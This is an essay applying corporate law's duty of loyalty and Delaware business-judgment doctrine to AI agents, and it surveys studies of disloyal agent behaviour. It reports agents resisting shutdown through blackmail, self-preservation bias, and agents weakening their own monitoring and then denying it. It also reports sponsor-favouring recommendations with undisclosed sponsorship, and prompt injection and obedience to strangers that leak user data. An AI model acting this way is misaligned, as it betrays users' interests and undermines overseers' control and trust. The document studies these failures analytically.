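# Corporate law's duty of loyalty as a model for policing self-dealing by AI agents

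## The duty of loyalty and what self-dealing by an AI agent means

The duty of loyalty is the legal rule that someone who holds power on another's behalf must use it for that person's benefit. Lawyers call the holder of such power a fiduciary; company directors and trustees are the usual examples. A newer question is whether a similar duty should govern AI agents, which are systems, usually built on a language model, that pursue a goal by choosing and taking actions with little step-by-step instruction. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) illustrates the question with a user who asks a shopping agent to buy an item for less than $500. The agent finds the item at $450 and at $425, but buys it at $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller.

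The user wanted to pay less than $500 and did, and will probably never learn that the cheaper offer existed, so nothing looks wrong from the outside. But a human buyer who did what the AI agent did would have broken the duty of loyalty, which the law of agency places on anyone who agrees to act for someone else (the principal).

AI shopping agents with commercial incentives already exist. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025), which discusses the same kind of purchase at greater length, cites Daydream, an AI shopping service that takes a 20% commission, and Amazon's agent Rufus, which Amazon expected to bring in $10 billion of extra sales in one year. Neither fact proves disloyalty, but even a flat 20% commission would pay the company $90 on the more expensive item and $85 on the cheaper one.

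Corporate law has long dealt with this sort of temptation, especially in Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated.

### Why people delegate, and why instructions run out

People delegate tasks because they lack the skills or have other uses for their time. The person delegating, called the principal, usually cannot see everything the agent does, and the agent may use that freedom for private ends. Economists call this an agency problem, and Sitkoff (2014), in *An Economic Theory of Fiduciary Law*, finds all the obvious fixes inadequate. Taking away the agent's discretion also removes most of the benefit of hiring one. Monitoring is hard when the principal hired the agent for skills the principal lacks. Results are also an unreliable measure of effort, since a house may sit unsold because the real estate agent was lazy, the owner asked too much or the market fell. Incentive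 pay helps, but it doesn't fully align the agent's interests with the principal's. On a 5% commission, $100 of extra effort that would add $1,000 to the sale price earns the real estate agent only $50, so the agent won't make the effort.

Companies face the same trade-off. According to *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026), owners give managers control so that someone can adapt to unexpected events, which a program fixed in advance could not do.

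Nobody can write complete instructions for an agent. Economists call the ideal a complete contingent contract, which states the agent's reward for every action in every possible state of the world. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) collects the reasons why real contracts fall short. Drafters fail to imagine some circumstances and decide that others are not worth the cost of drafting. Some terms would depend on facts that no court could verify. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose, expecting to renegotiate later or to let a judge fill it. Even a simple order for peas to arrive on Tuesday leaves out what should happen if a hurricane wipes out the crop.

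Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that most of these reasons also apply to AI, where the reward function, the formula that scores a system's behavior during training, corresponds to the contract. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle the point-scoring targets without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call such gaps between the reward and the intended goal "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable."

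Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also use an example from earlier safety research. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, and later a vase appears in its path. Its reward covers only boxes, so it ignores the vase. A human mover whose contract mentions only boxes walks around the vase, because she knows that a court or her employer would hold her responsible for breaking it and that other people would think it rude. Law and custom thus fill the gap in her contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people actually want) will need some similar support from outside the reward function.

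Agents built on language models handle cases like the vase much better than the robots in that example, because their training gives them a fair sense of what people leave unsaid. That does little for the shopper. The agent may correctly represent that the user would rather pay $425, but somebody else has filled the gap in the user's instructions. Companies that deploy agents routinely add their own instructions, called the system prompt, to whatever the user types. Riedl and Desai cite OpenAI's February 2025 specification for its models, which ranked the platform's instructions above the developer's and the developer's above the user's.

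Such a ranking is not disloyal in itself. A shop's own assistant that declines to discuss a competitor's product is working for the shop, and a sensible customer can tell. The conflict arises when a company offers the assistant as the buyer's agent while hidden instructions make it favor a seller.

### What a fiduciary owes

Fiduciary law leaves the gaps in the instructions open and lets a court judge the conduct afterwards. The fiduciary acts in the moment; later the principal may ask whether the action really served the principal's interests. In effect, Sitkoff writes, the court completes the contract after the fact, by working out what the parties would have agreed had they foreseen the situation. The prospect of liability is meant to keep the fiduciary honest in the meantime. Two strangers striking a bargain may each look out for themselves, but Sitkoff stresses that a fiduciary may not.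 (Software pays no damages, so for an AI agent the threat has to reach some person or company.)

Fiduciaries have two main duties, care and loyalty. The duty of care requires a fiduciary to be as informed and diligent as a prudent person in the same position. The duty of loyalty concerns whose interests the fiduciary's decisions serve. According to *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025), loyalty under American agency law forbids an agent to take a material benefit from the principal's transactions, support an adverse party in them, compete with the principal, or use the principal's property or confidential information for its own or a third party's purposes. A human fiduciary can do some of these things after fully disclosing the conflict and getting the principal's consent.

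Suppose the shopping agent had missed the $425 offer because it read only the first page of search results. The receipt and the $25 loss would be the same, but this would be a failure of care, not loyalty. Telling the two apart requires knowing why the agent chose as it did. Delaware law treats disloyalty more strictly. According to Delaware Corporate Law's *The Delaware Way*, a guide on the state's website, courts typically find a breach of care only where directors were grossly negligent, and a company's charter may free directors from paying damages for such a breach, but not for disloyalty.

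Whether conduct falls under the duty of care or the duty of loyalty can depend on what people know. In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) applies this idea to the signals that companies use to train AI assistants. Satisfaction ratings imperfectly measure users' interests, and relying on them is at first a matter of care. It can become a matter of loyalty once a company knows how the ratings mislead and doesn't fix the problem because doing so would reduce engagement.

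Lange also holds that someone can breach the duty of loyalty without harming anyone. A trustee who invests trust money in a venture she profits from is in breach even if the venture does well, because nobody can rely on her judgment when she has a conflict of interest. On this view, the company behind the shopping agent would be in breach even when its partner was the cheapest seller. Delaware law is more lenient with directors, who can defend a conflicted transaction by proving that it was fair.

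That leniency depends on a distinction between what directors ought to do and what a court will hold them to. The Delaware Court of Chancery explained it in *In re Trados* (2013), a lawsuit over the sale of a software company in which the preferred stockholders received about $49 million and the common stockholders nothing. The standard of conduct is what the duties of care and loyalty require. The standard of review is the test the court applies when someone challenges a decision, and it is always more forgiving than the standard of conduct. So a director can fall short of the standard of conduct and still win. An AI agent has rough counterparts to both. Its developer can specify how it ought to act, but how closely anyone should check a particular action is a separate question. Checking every action closely would lose much of the benefit of delegating.

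How closely a Delaware court reviews a decision by directors depends mainly on whether they had a conflict of interest. If most of the directors had no personal stake, the court presumes that they acted properly (the business judgment rule) and will not second-guess a decision made with due care and in good faith, even if it turned out badly. If most of them had a stake, they must generally prove that the transaction was entirely fair, in both process and price. Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors* describes a middle tier, enhanced scrutiny, for recurring situations such as a hostile takeover bid, in which even directors without a direct stake may be tempted.

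This arrangement is appealing for AI because a judge can find out who stood to gain from a decision without knowing more about business than the directors. Someone overseeing an AI agent may likewise be unable to tell whether it picked the best supplier or wrote the best code, but still be able to discover that the supplier was paying the agent's maker. It is less clear whether overseers can discover such conflicts in practice.

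### Three kinds of self-dealing

Self-dealing means using entrusted power in a way that gives the decision-maker, or someone tied to the decision-maker, a benefit that the principal does not share. With a human agent, the benefit is usually money and easy to picture. With an AI agent, self-dealing has to cover three different situations.

One form of self-dealing is when the agent favors its developer (the company that trained the model) or its deployer (the company that offers the agent to users). The $450 purchase is an example. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) describes another, in which a platform has taken funding from payday lenders and its chatbot advises a user on small-business loans. Writing in early 2025, Kolt found only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own, but thought it no surprise that agents built by for-profit companies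 lack single-minded loyalty to their users.

The company's gain need not be financial. In a variant by Riedl and Desai, the agent buys the more expensive of two identical phonographs because its vendor has committed to ending animal cruelty, which fits the values the developer trained into the agent. Nobody earns a commission, but the agent has put the developer's preferences ahead of the buyer's at the buyer's expense, and Riedl and Desai treat this as a loyalty problem too. This case is harder than the seller's deal because many users would share the preference, and few people would want an agent with no scruples about where it shops.

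An outside party may also get the agent to serve that party's interests. When a human buyer takes a bribe from the seller, the buyer supports an adverse party in the principal's own transaction. An AI agent can't keep a bribe, but a seller could hide text in a product page that the agent treats as an instruction to buy from that seller. The company behind the agent gains nothing from this and may not know about it. In the $450 case, an outside seller also benefits, but through a deal the company made.

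Finally, the agent may favor itself: its continued operation, its computing resources, its permissions, or the evaluation that determines whether people keep using it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield described a system that predicts its designers will rewrite its reward function and withholds information to preserve the old one. They also discussed systems that resist shutdown, and in 2018 they called the subject speculative.

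Corporate lawyers will recognize the problem of an AI agent whose choices favor its own continuation and harm its principal. The duty of loyalty forbids directors to take unreasonable steps to keep their seats, and courts apply enhanced scrutiny to takeover defenses largely because they worry that the board is protecting its own jobs. The principal has the same problem whether or not the AI agent really wants anything.

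These situations probably need different defenses. A company knows about its own deals and could list them in advance, but it may not know that a seller has captured its agent. An agent that favors itself might distort the records a reviewer would rely on.

### Two uses of the template

People who propose fiduciary law as a template for AI agents may mean either a legal duty on the companies behind an agent or a design for reviewing what the agent does. Early writers pursued both at once. *AI loyalty* (Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues, 2020), written when the assistants in question were Siri and Alexa, defines an AI system as loyal to the degree that its design minimizes conflicts of interest, makes them transparent and puts the user's interests first.

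They proposed that designers remove clear conflicts of interest, tell users prominently about any that remain, and let users or auditors inspect the system's goals. They listed options for lawmakers, such as new legislation, enforcement against deceptive trade practices, and implied terms in contracts. They also suggested that a company earn its money from people's use of the assistant, for instance through a subscription, so that its revenue would not depend on what the assistant recommends. They presumed that the assistant would have no interests of its own and so could be more loyal than any doctor or lawyer. That assumption rules out an agent that favors itself, which they left as a question about future systems.

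Lange's recent account places the duty on companies. Lange argues that a company that builds an assistant to present itself as acting for the user, and invites the user's reliance, has undertaken to act in the user's interest, whatever the terms of service say. The company must then eliminate a conflict of interest if it can, neutralize it if it cannot, and stop the conflicted activity if neither is possible. For the shopping agent, that could mean dropping the deal with the seller, keeping the people who negotiate such deals away from the agent's instructions, or no longer presenting the agent as acting for the buyer. Lange focuses more on how companies organize themselves than on individual lawsuits.

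Erickson notes that conversational AI currently owes its users no fiduciary duty. Erickson answers the objection that a tool cannot owe anybody anything by saying that the duty could fall on the companies that design and deploy it. Erickson uses the term "fiduciary design" to join the legal standard to the engineering one.

The other use, in design and testing, needs no court. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) sets out a procedure in which the designer studies the system's context, identifies its principals, works out their best interests, and only then builds for loyalty and care. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test for AI agents that bargain on a person's behalf, turns five duties from agency law into events that a program can look for in the agent's log. It defines loyalty as never binding the principal to terms worse than the principal's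 current limit. The $450 purchase passes that check because the limit was $500. The $25 overpayment would show up only in a separate figure for the surplus the agent obtained. To catch the disloyalty, a reviewer would have to know about the deal with the seller, or at least about the $425 offer.

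## Evidence that AI agents favor interests other than the user's

In an experiment, the researchers write the deal and set the prices, so they can spot a disloyal purchase that a real shopper would miss. It is harder to explain why the agent made it. An agent that recommends the more expensive flight may be following an instruction from the company that runs it, in which case the company is at fault. It may have an unintended preference that it picked up in training, which is closer to a human fiduciary's temptation. Or it may have made a mistake. The experiments so far include examples of all three, though clear cases of preference are the rarest.

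### Favoring the company behind the agent

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 language models on a decision much like the $450 purchase. Each model played a flight-booking assistant for a company that earned extra commission from a few airlines. The system prompt suggested but did not require that the model prioritize those airlines. When a user asked for a flight, the model had two options, and the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much. Wu and colleagues picked the sponsored airlines at random in each trial so that any bias a model had toward a particular airline would cancel out.

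Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. Newer models have since superseded all four. The models recommended the sponsored flight 64% of the time to users whose messages suggested a privileged background and 49% of the time to users who seemed disadvantaged. The gap may reflect the fact that a higher fare hurts a rich traveler less, but that would be a weak justification if a human travel agent did the same.

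The company had asked for this behavior, so these results mostly show obedience. But the prompt left the models a choice, and two follow-up experiments give some idea of how they made it.

In one experiment, Wu and colleagues varied the commission (1%, 10% or 20%) and the user's wealth (from $400 to $200,000), then fitted a formula to each model's choices. In the formula, the odds of recommending the sponsored flight depend on a fixed leaning toward it, the extra cost as a share of the user's wealth, and the commission in dollars. Almost all the models had a moderate to strong fixed leaning, and most also responded to the extra cost relative to the user's wealth. The size of the commission had a less consistent effect, perhaps because some models already recommended the sponsored flight so often that the rate could rise little further. Many of the models seem to have favored the sponsored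 flight simply because the prompt mentioned a sponsor, whereas a corrupt human broker would presumably care about the size of the kickback.

The other follow-up told the models to serve only the customer, only the company, or both equally. Most models shifted their recommendations as instructed, though many still recommended some sponsored flights when told to put the customer first. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini became more likely to recommend the sponsored flight in nearly every condition, with rates often above 90% even when told to serve only the customer. Claude 4.5 Opus, with extended reasoning off, became much less likely to recommend it under every instruction, including the one to serve only the company. Obedience can't explain either result. The GPT models seem simply to have made a mistake, while training may have made Claude favor the user.

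Wu and colleagues also tested what the models told users who asked to book a particular airline that was not a sponsor. Every model at least sometimes brought up the sponsored alternative. The researchers found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers, but when a model brought up the sponsored flight, it omitted the price 21% of the time on average and did not disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus, which did comparatively well on recommendations, did not disclose the sponsorship in at least 95% of such cases. This may only reflect a habit of not repeating the system prompt, but whatever the reason for the omission, a principal cannot consent to a conflict of interest without knowing about it.

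The most worrying result concerned payday loans, which are short-term and very expensive. The system prompt told the model to promote certain payday lenders when doing so was "necessary for the user's benefit," and a user in serious financial trouble asked for advice. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never recommended the lenders, but every other model in this test did so at least 60% of the time. A model that followed the instruction to the letter would rarely have mentioned a lender, so obedience doesn't easily explain this result. The other models either misjudged what would benefit the user or treated any mention of promotion as an order to promote.

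*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated these experiments on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time and the OpenAI models 53.0%. In the payday loan test, the OpenAI models promoted a lender in all 200 trials and the open-weight models in 958 of 1,000.

Maier and colleagues also found that when the user first asked for a neutral table comparing the options, sponsored recommendations fell to 1.0% for the open-weight models and to zero for the OpenAI models. That one short request had such an effect is good evidence that the models' preference for the sponsor was weak. But it only helps shoppers who know to ask, and the researchers do not expect comparison shopping to solve the payday loan problem.

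The exact percentages in this sort of research deserve some suspicion, because grading errors can change them greatly. Maier and colleagues used another language model to grade the answers. In their first attempt, the grader had too little room to finish its reasoning, and the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7%, when the original results implied about 65%. In another early version, the grader could read the tested model's private reasoning and counted the sponsorship as disclosed because the word "sponsoring" appeared there. That cut the measured rate of concealment from about 96% to 3%.

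All of these tests used simulated users, so they do not show that anybody ended up worse off. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) summarizes two experiments that Salvi and colleagues ran with 2,012 real people. A chatbot that actively persuaded people got many more of them to choose sponsored e-books than ordinary placement in search results did. When people then chose between keeping their book and taking $1, Salvi and colleagues found no significant sign that the persuaded group valued their books less. But an e-book is a low-stakes purchase, and a test with a $1 alternative can't detect much. On Lange's view, a breach of loyalty doesn't require harm, so the result would not excuse the chatbot's maker.

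People are also bad at noticing ads worked into a chatbot's answers. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), few participants spotted undisclosed ads. Some found the advertising chatbot more credible because its mentions of brands looked like references.

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) looks for bias that nobody had asked for, whereas in the earlier examples a company had requested it. The paper reports 72 experiments on eight models, using about 41,000 queries. In the basic task, the model gets a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and writes one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini, next to each. A model with no preference would match its own name with the pleasant words, and its rival's with the unpleasant ones, about half the time. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, tested through their public websites, did so for 87% to 98% of the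 words. Models showed the same preference for their own companies and chief executives.

When Lehr and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-4o through OpenAI's interface for programmers, the preference disappeared, with scores of 51% and 53%, probably because the model had no system prompt there identifying it as ChatGPT. Adding one line saying so brought the scores back above 90%. When the line instead said that the model was Gemini or Claude, GPT-4o preferred that rival almost every time. The effect appeared even with an invented model called Kingo.

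This is a preference in a fairly strong sense. The models were not instructed to show it, and telling Gemini to be neutral and unbiased did not reduce it. But it follows whatever name the model has been given, so it is not loyalty to the company that trained the model. Sorting words is also a contrived task, very different from spending someone's money. However, Lehr and colleagues found similar effects when models evaluated job candidates and proposals for AI technology, and an agent that helps a business choose its software could evaluate such proposals fairly often. A deployer could perhaps avoid much of the problem by not telling the agent which model it is.

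AI models can also be biased toward other AI systems. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that models favor a consensus more when it is labeled as coming from other AIs. Several studies have also found that AI evaluators prefer their own output, which could affect how one model reviews another.

### Capture by outsiders

Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that AI agents can end up serving outsiders without a bribe or any other selfish motive. An AI agent cannot reliably verify who its legitimate user is. It processes everything it reads, including a stranger's email, through the same reasoning as the user's requests, and its training rewards it for responding to instructions. Developers have trained models to rank instructions by source, but Cheong and colleagues say these failures persist in deployed systems.

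*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) gives many examples of AI agents favoring interests other than their user's. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers tried to mislead a group of agents that had their own email accounts, files and chat channels. Some agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and others on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model. Each agent had an owner, but the agents carried out most requests from other people as long as nothing looked obviously harmful, even when the request did nothing for the owner. One agent gave a stranger a list of 124 emails after he claimed to be in a hurry. Another refused to reveal a Social Security number but then passed on the whole email that contained it.

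These failures look like simple mistakes about who was entitled to give instructions. No company had told the agents to obey strangers, and the agents gained nothing by obeying them. They also resisted some of the attacks, and one refused to set up a meeting with its owner because the request seemed suspicious. The setting was more natural than most experiments because the tools and conversations were real. However, the researchers were deliberately trying to break the agents, and the software was at an early stage. Shapira and colleagues aimed to show that such failures exist and did not estimate how often they occur.

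An outsider can profit from an agent without hijacking it. A tenant's assistant, trained to be helpful, may tell a landlord who asks how flexible the tenant is on the rent. *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 10,298 samples around this problem and defines loyalty as controlling information in both directions. A loyal agent keeps the other side from learning things it could exploit, and keeps the other side's manipulation from influencing its own decisions.

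Three of the benchmark's six domains test for leaks. They cover bargaining, seeking redress, and dealing with gatekeepers, such as people who decide on applications. The agent knows private facts that it does not need to reveal to do its job. After it replies, a second language model plays the opponent and tries to work out those facts from the conversation alone. Each fact has a weight from 1 to 3 for how damaging its disclosure would be, and a score from 0 to 1 for how much of it the opponent could recover. The leakage score is the weighted average of these recovery scores. Suppose a tenant's maximum rent has a weight of 3 and the date her current lease ends has a weight of 1. A reply that gives away the maximum and hides the date would score 75%.

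The remaining domains (financial advice, shopping and general information) test whether the agent can be manipulated. The agent has to choose among several options using evidence the principal has authorized, but someone has added material such as fake endorsements or false urgency. Its choice counts as correct if it matches the one the authorized evidence supports.

Huang and colleagues then trained three small models on the benchmark. In the leakage tasks, they rewarded each model for progress on the task and subtracted half its leakage score.

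| Model | Private information leaked | Correct decisions under manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.3% | 87.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.3% | 84.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 37.0% | 58.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after training | 5.6% | 71.3% |
| Marin-8B, before training | 56.6% | 51.6% |
| Marin-8B, after training | 13.0% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 57.7% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, after training | 19.0% | 65.7% |

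After training, the two models with 8 billion parameters (Llama and Marin) leaked 31 and 44 percentage points less. They also made more progress on their tasks, so the reduction did not come from refusing to talk. False or misleading statements appeared in at most 3.1% of replies, with similar rates before and after training. The trained Llama model kept about four fifths of its improvement against an opponent that was not used in its training.

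Reminding the model of its duty in the prompt worked less well. It roughly halved Llama's leakage, did not change Marin's, and slightly increased Claude Opus 4.8's. Training Qwen on mathematics did not make it more loyal, so this kind of loyalty does not seem to come automatically with greater ability.

The other party in these tests was always simulated, and language models did most of the grading, although their leakage scores agreed fairly well with human ratings on a small sample. The manipulation figures are harder to interpret than the leakage figures because a weak model may choose badly without being manipulated. After training, the main remaining problem was poor reasoning about genuine evidence.

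Huang and colleagues call all of this a failure of loyalty, but no one instructed the agents to leak information and they had nothing to gain from it. In legal terms it looks more like carelessness. Agency law does forbid an agent to disclose the principal's information without permission, so a human agent who accidentally revealed a client's maximum rent could still face legal consequences. But neither the agent nor its company has a stake in such a leak, so a reviewer who looked closely only at decisions with such a stake would miss it.

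### The agent's own stake

The best-known evidence that agents protect themselves comes from a 2025 study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The study tested 16 models from several developers in simulated companies. Models that would normally refuse harmful requests sometimes used blackmail or corporate espionage when their goals required it. In one scenario, a model could try to prevent its own shutdown by threatening to reveal a person's affair. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did this 96% of the time, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%.

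A director who blackmailed a shareholder to stay on the board would be an extreme case of disloyalty. No one told the models to do anything like this, and they acknowledged the ethical problem before going ahead, so it wasn't a mistake. That leaves some sort of preference as the explanation, though not necessarily a preference for survival. A model might resist shutdown because it could not otherwise finish the work the company had given it, which would be a kind of excessive obedience. The setting was also highly contrived, because the researchers had arranged for the model to face a threat and to hold compromising information about the person behind it. A shopping assistant would rarely be in that position.

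Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic almost never behave this way in the same scenarios, although some other developers' models still do. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) describes a small replication with 48 runs, covering the blackmail scenario and a corporate espionage scenario. The models clearly refused to commit espionage. Some answers in the blackmail scenario ran out of space, but those were also heading toward refusal. The models may have become safer, or they may have learned to handle these particular scenarios, which have been public for some time and may well be in their training data. The study concludes that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios.

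*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a subtler test that involves no crimes. It asks a model twice whether a company should replace one AI system with another, giving the same performance figures each time. In one version the model is the system facing replacement, and in the other it is the proposed replacement. There may be good reasons to keep an existing system when the new one is only 1% better, but those reasons apply equally in both roles. If the model's answer changes with its role, something other than the figures must be affecting it.

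The bias was strongest when the difference in performance was under 2%, which is when either answer would be easiest to justify. Such bias seems a more realistic worry than blackmail, because businesses ask AI models for advice about software, and a slightly slanted recommendation would attract no attention. It is also better evidence of preference, since the experiment changes only the model's role. But the role comes from the prompt, like the names in Lehr and colleagues' experiments, so the result doesn't establish that the model has a lasting interest of its own.

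Anthropic's line of research has since moved beyond blackmail. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) presents case studies in which leading models, working as autonomous agents, sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabeled material and coached whistleblowers. The case studies are not estimates of how often such behavior occurs, and not all of them involve self-protection. An agent that assists fraud may be too obedient. Many people would approve of an agent coaching a whistleblower, but that agent may be putting values from its training ahead of its principal's wishes, much like the agent that bought the more expensive phonograph because of its vendor's stand on animal cruelty.

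In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had weakened an internal safety monitoring system during coding tasks (Reuters, *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System*, 2026) and that one agent then denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). This happened during actual work, so the objection that researchers staged the behavior does not apply. But the incident does not show whether the agents wanted to avoid being watched or treated the monitor as one more obstacle to finishing their tasks, because either would lead to much the same behavior.

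### How often this happens in ordinary use

Nobody has a good estimate of how often AI agents favor other interests over their users'. The experiments measure how often a model misbehaves once a researcher has created a conflict of interest, not how often users encounter one. If a model recommends sponsored flights 80% of the time when a prompt asks it to, but only one booking service in a hundred uses such a prompt, most travelers are unaffected.

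The best available count is of advertising in the tools that agents use. Many agents connect to outside services through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. An agent looking for a hotel, for instance, might query a travel service's server and get back results, some of which may be paid. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer et al., 2026) examined 101,363 of these public servers in November 2026. Only 579, or 0.57%, showed any evidence of advertising, and 226 returned ads in response to test queries.

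Only 9.3% of the ads were explicitly marked as sponsored. Pouryousef and colleagues looked for five kinds of disclosure, such as the advertiser's name and the reason for showing the ad, and 42.2% of the ads had none. Almost two thirds of the links hid where they led. Many of the ads were affiliate links, which earn the server's operator a commission if the user buys something. The operator may have chosen those results on their merits and added the commission afterwards, or the commission may have influenced the choice. An agent that receives an unlabeled link can't easily tell which.

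When Pouryousef and colleagues changed a query's purpose but not its subject, for example by adding an intention to buy, the servers returned a substantially different set of ads. The amount of disclosure did not change.

These conflicts are closer to capture by an outsider than to the $450 purchase, because the company behind the agent may have no deal with anyone and may not know that a tool its agent relies on is earning commissions. But the outsider need not deceive or instruct the agent, and can influence its choice just by supplying the list of options.

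The 0.57% figure probably understates advertising on such servers, because Pouryousef and colleagues could not look inside the 159,724 servers that require a login. It also counts servers rather than purchases, so a single popular shopping service could matter more than thousands of obscure ones. The study covers only what reaches the agent, and does not examine whether the agent then recommends the paid item or passes the label on to the user.

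Pouryousef and colleagues know of only one audit of a deployed chatbot's own ads. It found that ChatGPT shows them below the answer, separate from the generated text. This is much safer than the arrangement Wu and colleagues tested, where the sponsorship was in the model's instructions and could affect the recommendation itself. But an audit of visible ads can't rule out hidden instructions.

Other forms of self-dealing would be even harder for outsiders to count. Cheong and colleagues mention a provider that uses its customers' conversations to train competing models, or that quietly gives less computing power to people on cheaper plans. A user who gets a slightly worse answer for that reason has nothing to compare it with. The company has records that would show what happened, but it also has a reason not to check them.

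## Why courts defer to business judgments, and whether agents qualify

In 1995 the Walt Disney Company hired Michael Ovitz as its president for five years. It dismissed him after fourteen months, with severance worth about $130 million. Stockholders sued Ovitz and the directors, and lost in the Delaware courts in 2006 after nine years of litigation. Hiring him on those terms was an expensive mistake, but Delaware law does not hold directors liable for honest mistakes.

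Like corporate directors, AI agents make expensive mistakes, and someone has to decide how many of their choices to second-guess. Whether Delaware courts' deference to directors is a sensible model for AI agents depends on the reasons for it, and several of those reasons depend on facts about people.

### How the presumption works

The usual source for the business judgment rule is *Aronson v. Lewis* (1984), which Open Casebook reprints. A parking company had agreed to pay Leo Fink, a 75-year-old director who owned 47% of its stock, $150,000 a year plus a share of the profits as an employee, followed by consulting fees for life. He would get the money even if he became unable to work. Harry Lewis, a stockholder, sued on the company's behalf without first asking the board to act, because he thought directors chosen by Fink would never sue Fink.

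The Delaware Supreme Court held that Lewis had not alleged enough. Courts presume that directors "acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief" that they were serving the company, and the challenger has to overcome that presumption. To sue without asking the board, Lewis needed particular facts that raised a reasonable doubt about the directors' independence or about whether they had used valid business judgment. It wasn't enough that Fink owned 47% of the stock and had picked the directors. Lewis had to show that they were beholden to him, and the court gave him a chance to amend his complaint. (Delaware revised this test for suits on a company's behalf in 2021, but the presumption itself remains.)

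A plaintiff can rebut the presumption by showing that most of the directors had a conflict of interest, that they failed to inform themselves, or that they acted in bad faith. The directors must then generally prove that the transaction was fair. If the plaintiff shows none of these, the court asks only whether the decision was rational, meaning one logical way to pursue the company's goals. Plaintiffs rarely win at that point, but they can do so by proving waste, which is an exchange so one-sided that no sensible businessperson would think the company got adequate value, or by showing that only bad faith could explain the decision.

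The business judgment rule protects only decisions. Under *Aronson*, directors get no protection if they abdicate their role or fail to act without having considered the matter, but a deliberate choice to do nothing counts as a decision. The same distinction makes sense for AI agents. A shopping agent that compares two offers and picks the more expensive one for its faster delivery has made a judgment, but if it buys whatever a seller's recommendation tool returns first, there is no judgment to defer to.

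### The company sold in two hours

*Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) shows how badly directors without a conflict of interest must behave before they lose the business judgment rule's protection. Open Casebook's *The Duty of Care* describes it as the one case in which Delaware courts held such directors liable for damages for breaching their duty of care.

Jerome Van Gorkom, who ran the railcar-leasing company Trans Union and was close to retirement, decided to propose selling it for $55 a share. He had calculated that price from what a buyer could finance with borrowed money, not from what the company was worth. He took the proposal to Jay Pritzker, a takeover specialist, who agreed to the price and demanded an answer within three days.

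On Saturday, September 20, 1980, Van Gorkom explained the deal to the board in a 20-minute talk. The directors had no documents to study, and Van Gorkom had not read the merger agreement. He didn't mention that the $55 figure was his idea. The chief financial officer told the board that $55 was at the bottom of the fair range. The directors approved the sale after about two hours. Van Gorkom signed the agreement that evening, still without having read it, at a party for the opening of the Chicago opera season.

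Nobody accused the directors of self-dealing. They knew the business well, and the price was far above the stock's market price of about $38. The trial court ruled for them, but the Delaware Supreme Court reversed and found them grossly negligent in failing to inform themselves, with two justices dissenting. The premium did not help the directors, because they believed the market undervalued the company but had never worked out what it was really worth. The court also held that what they learned in the following months did not make their September decision an informed one. The case settled for $23.5 million. Insurance covered $10 million, and Pritzker paid the rest.

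This test should work quite well for AI agents, because a reviewer can apply it by looking at the process, without knowing whether the decision was good. The agent's log would show which documents it opened and whether it compared the price with anything. But the amount of research is weak evidence that the test is met. After *Van Gorkom*, boards began to pay investment banks for opinions that a price was fair, partly to protect themselves, and an AI agent can open fifty documents in a minute. A reviewer would need to check whether anything in those documents could have changed the agent's decision.

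The *Van Gorkom* decision alarmed directors, and the cost of insuring them rose sharply. Delaware's legislature responded with § 102(b)(7) of its corporation law, which lets charters waive damages for breaches of care. A charter cannot waive damages for disloyalty, bad faith, intentional misconduct, knowing violations of law, unlawful dividends, or transactions that gave the director an improper personal benefit. The section covers only money damages, so a court can still block a careless deal before it closes. Nearly all large Delaware companies have adopted such a clause, and Open Casebook doubts that a Delaware court would impose liability on the same facts today even without one.

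A similar rule for the companies behind AI agents would let them disclaim liability to users for an agent's honest mistakes but not for its self-dealing. It is less clear whether that would be fair. Stockholders vote on changes to the charter and share in the savings if better directors agree to serve, while users who click through terms of service have much less say.

### Expertise and hindsight

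A corporate officer who misjudges what consumers want will almost never have to pay damages, while a driver who misjudges a distance and hits a pedestrian probably will. *Joy v. North* (1982), a federal appeals case about a bank's loans to a company that employed the chief executive's son, draws this contrast and gives several reasons for it.

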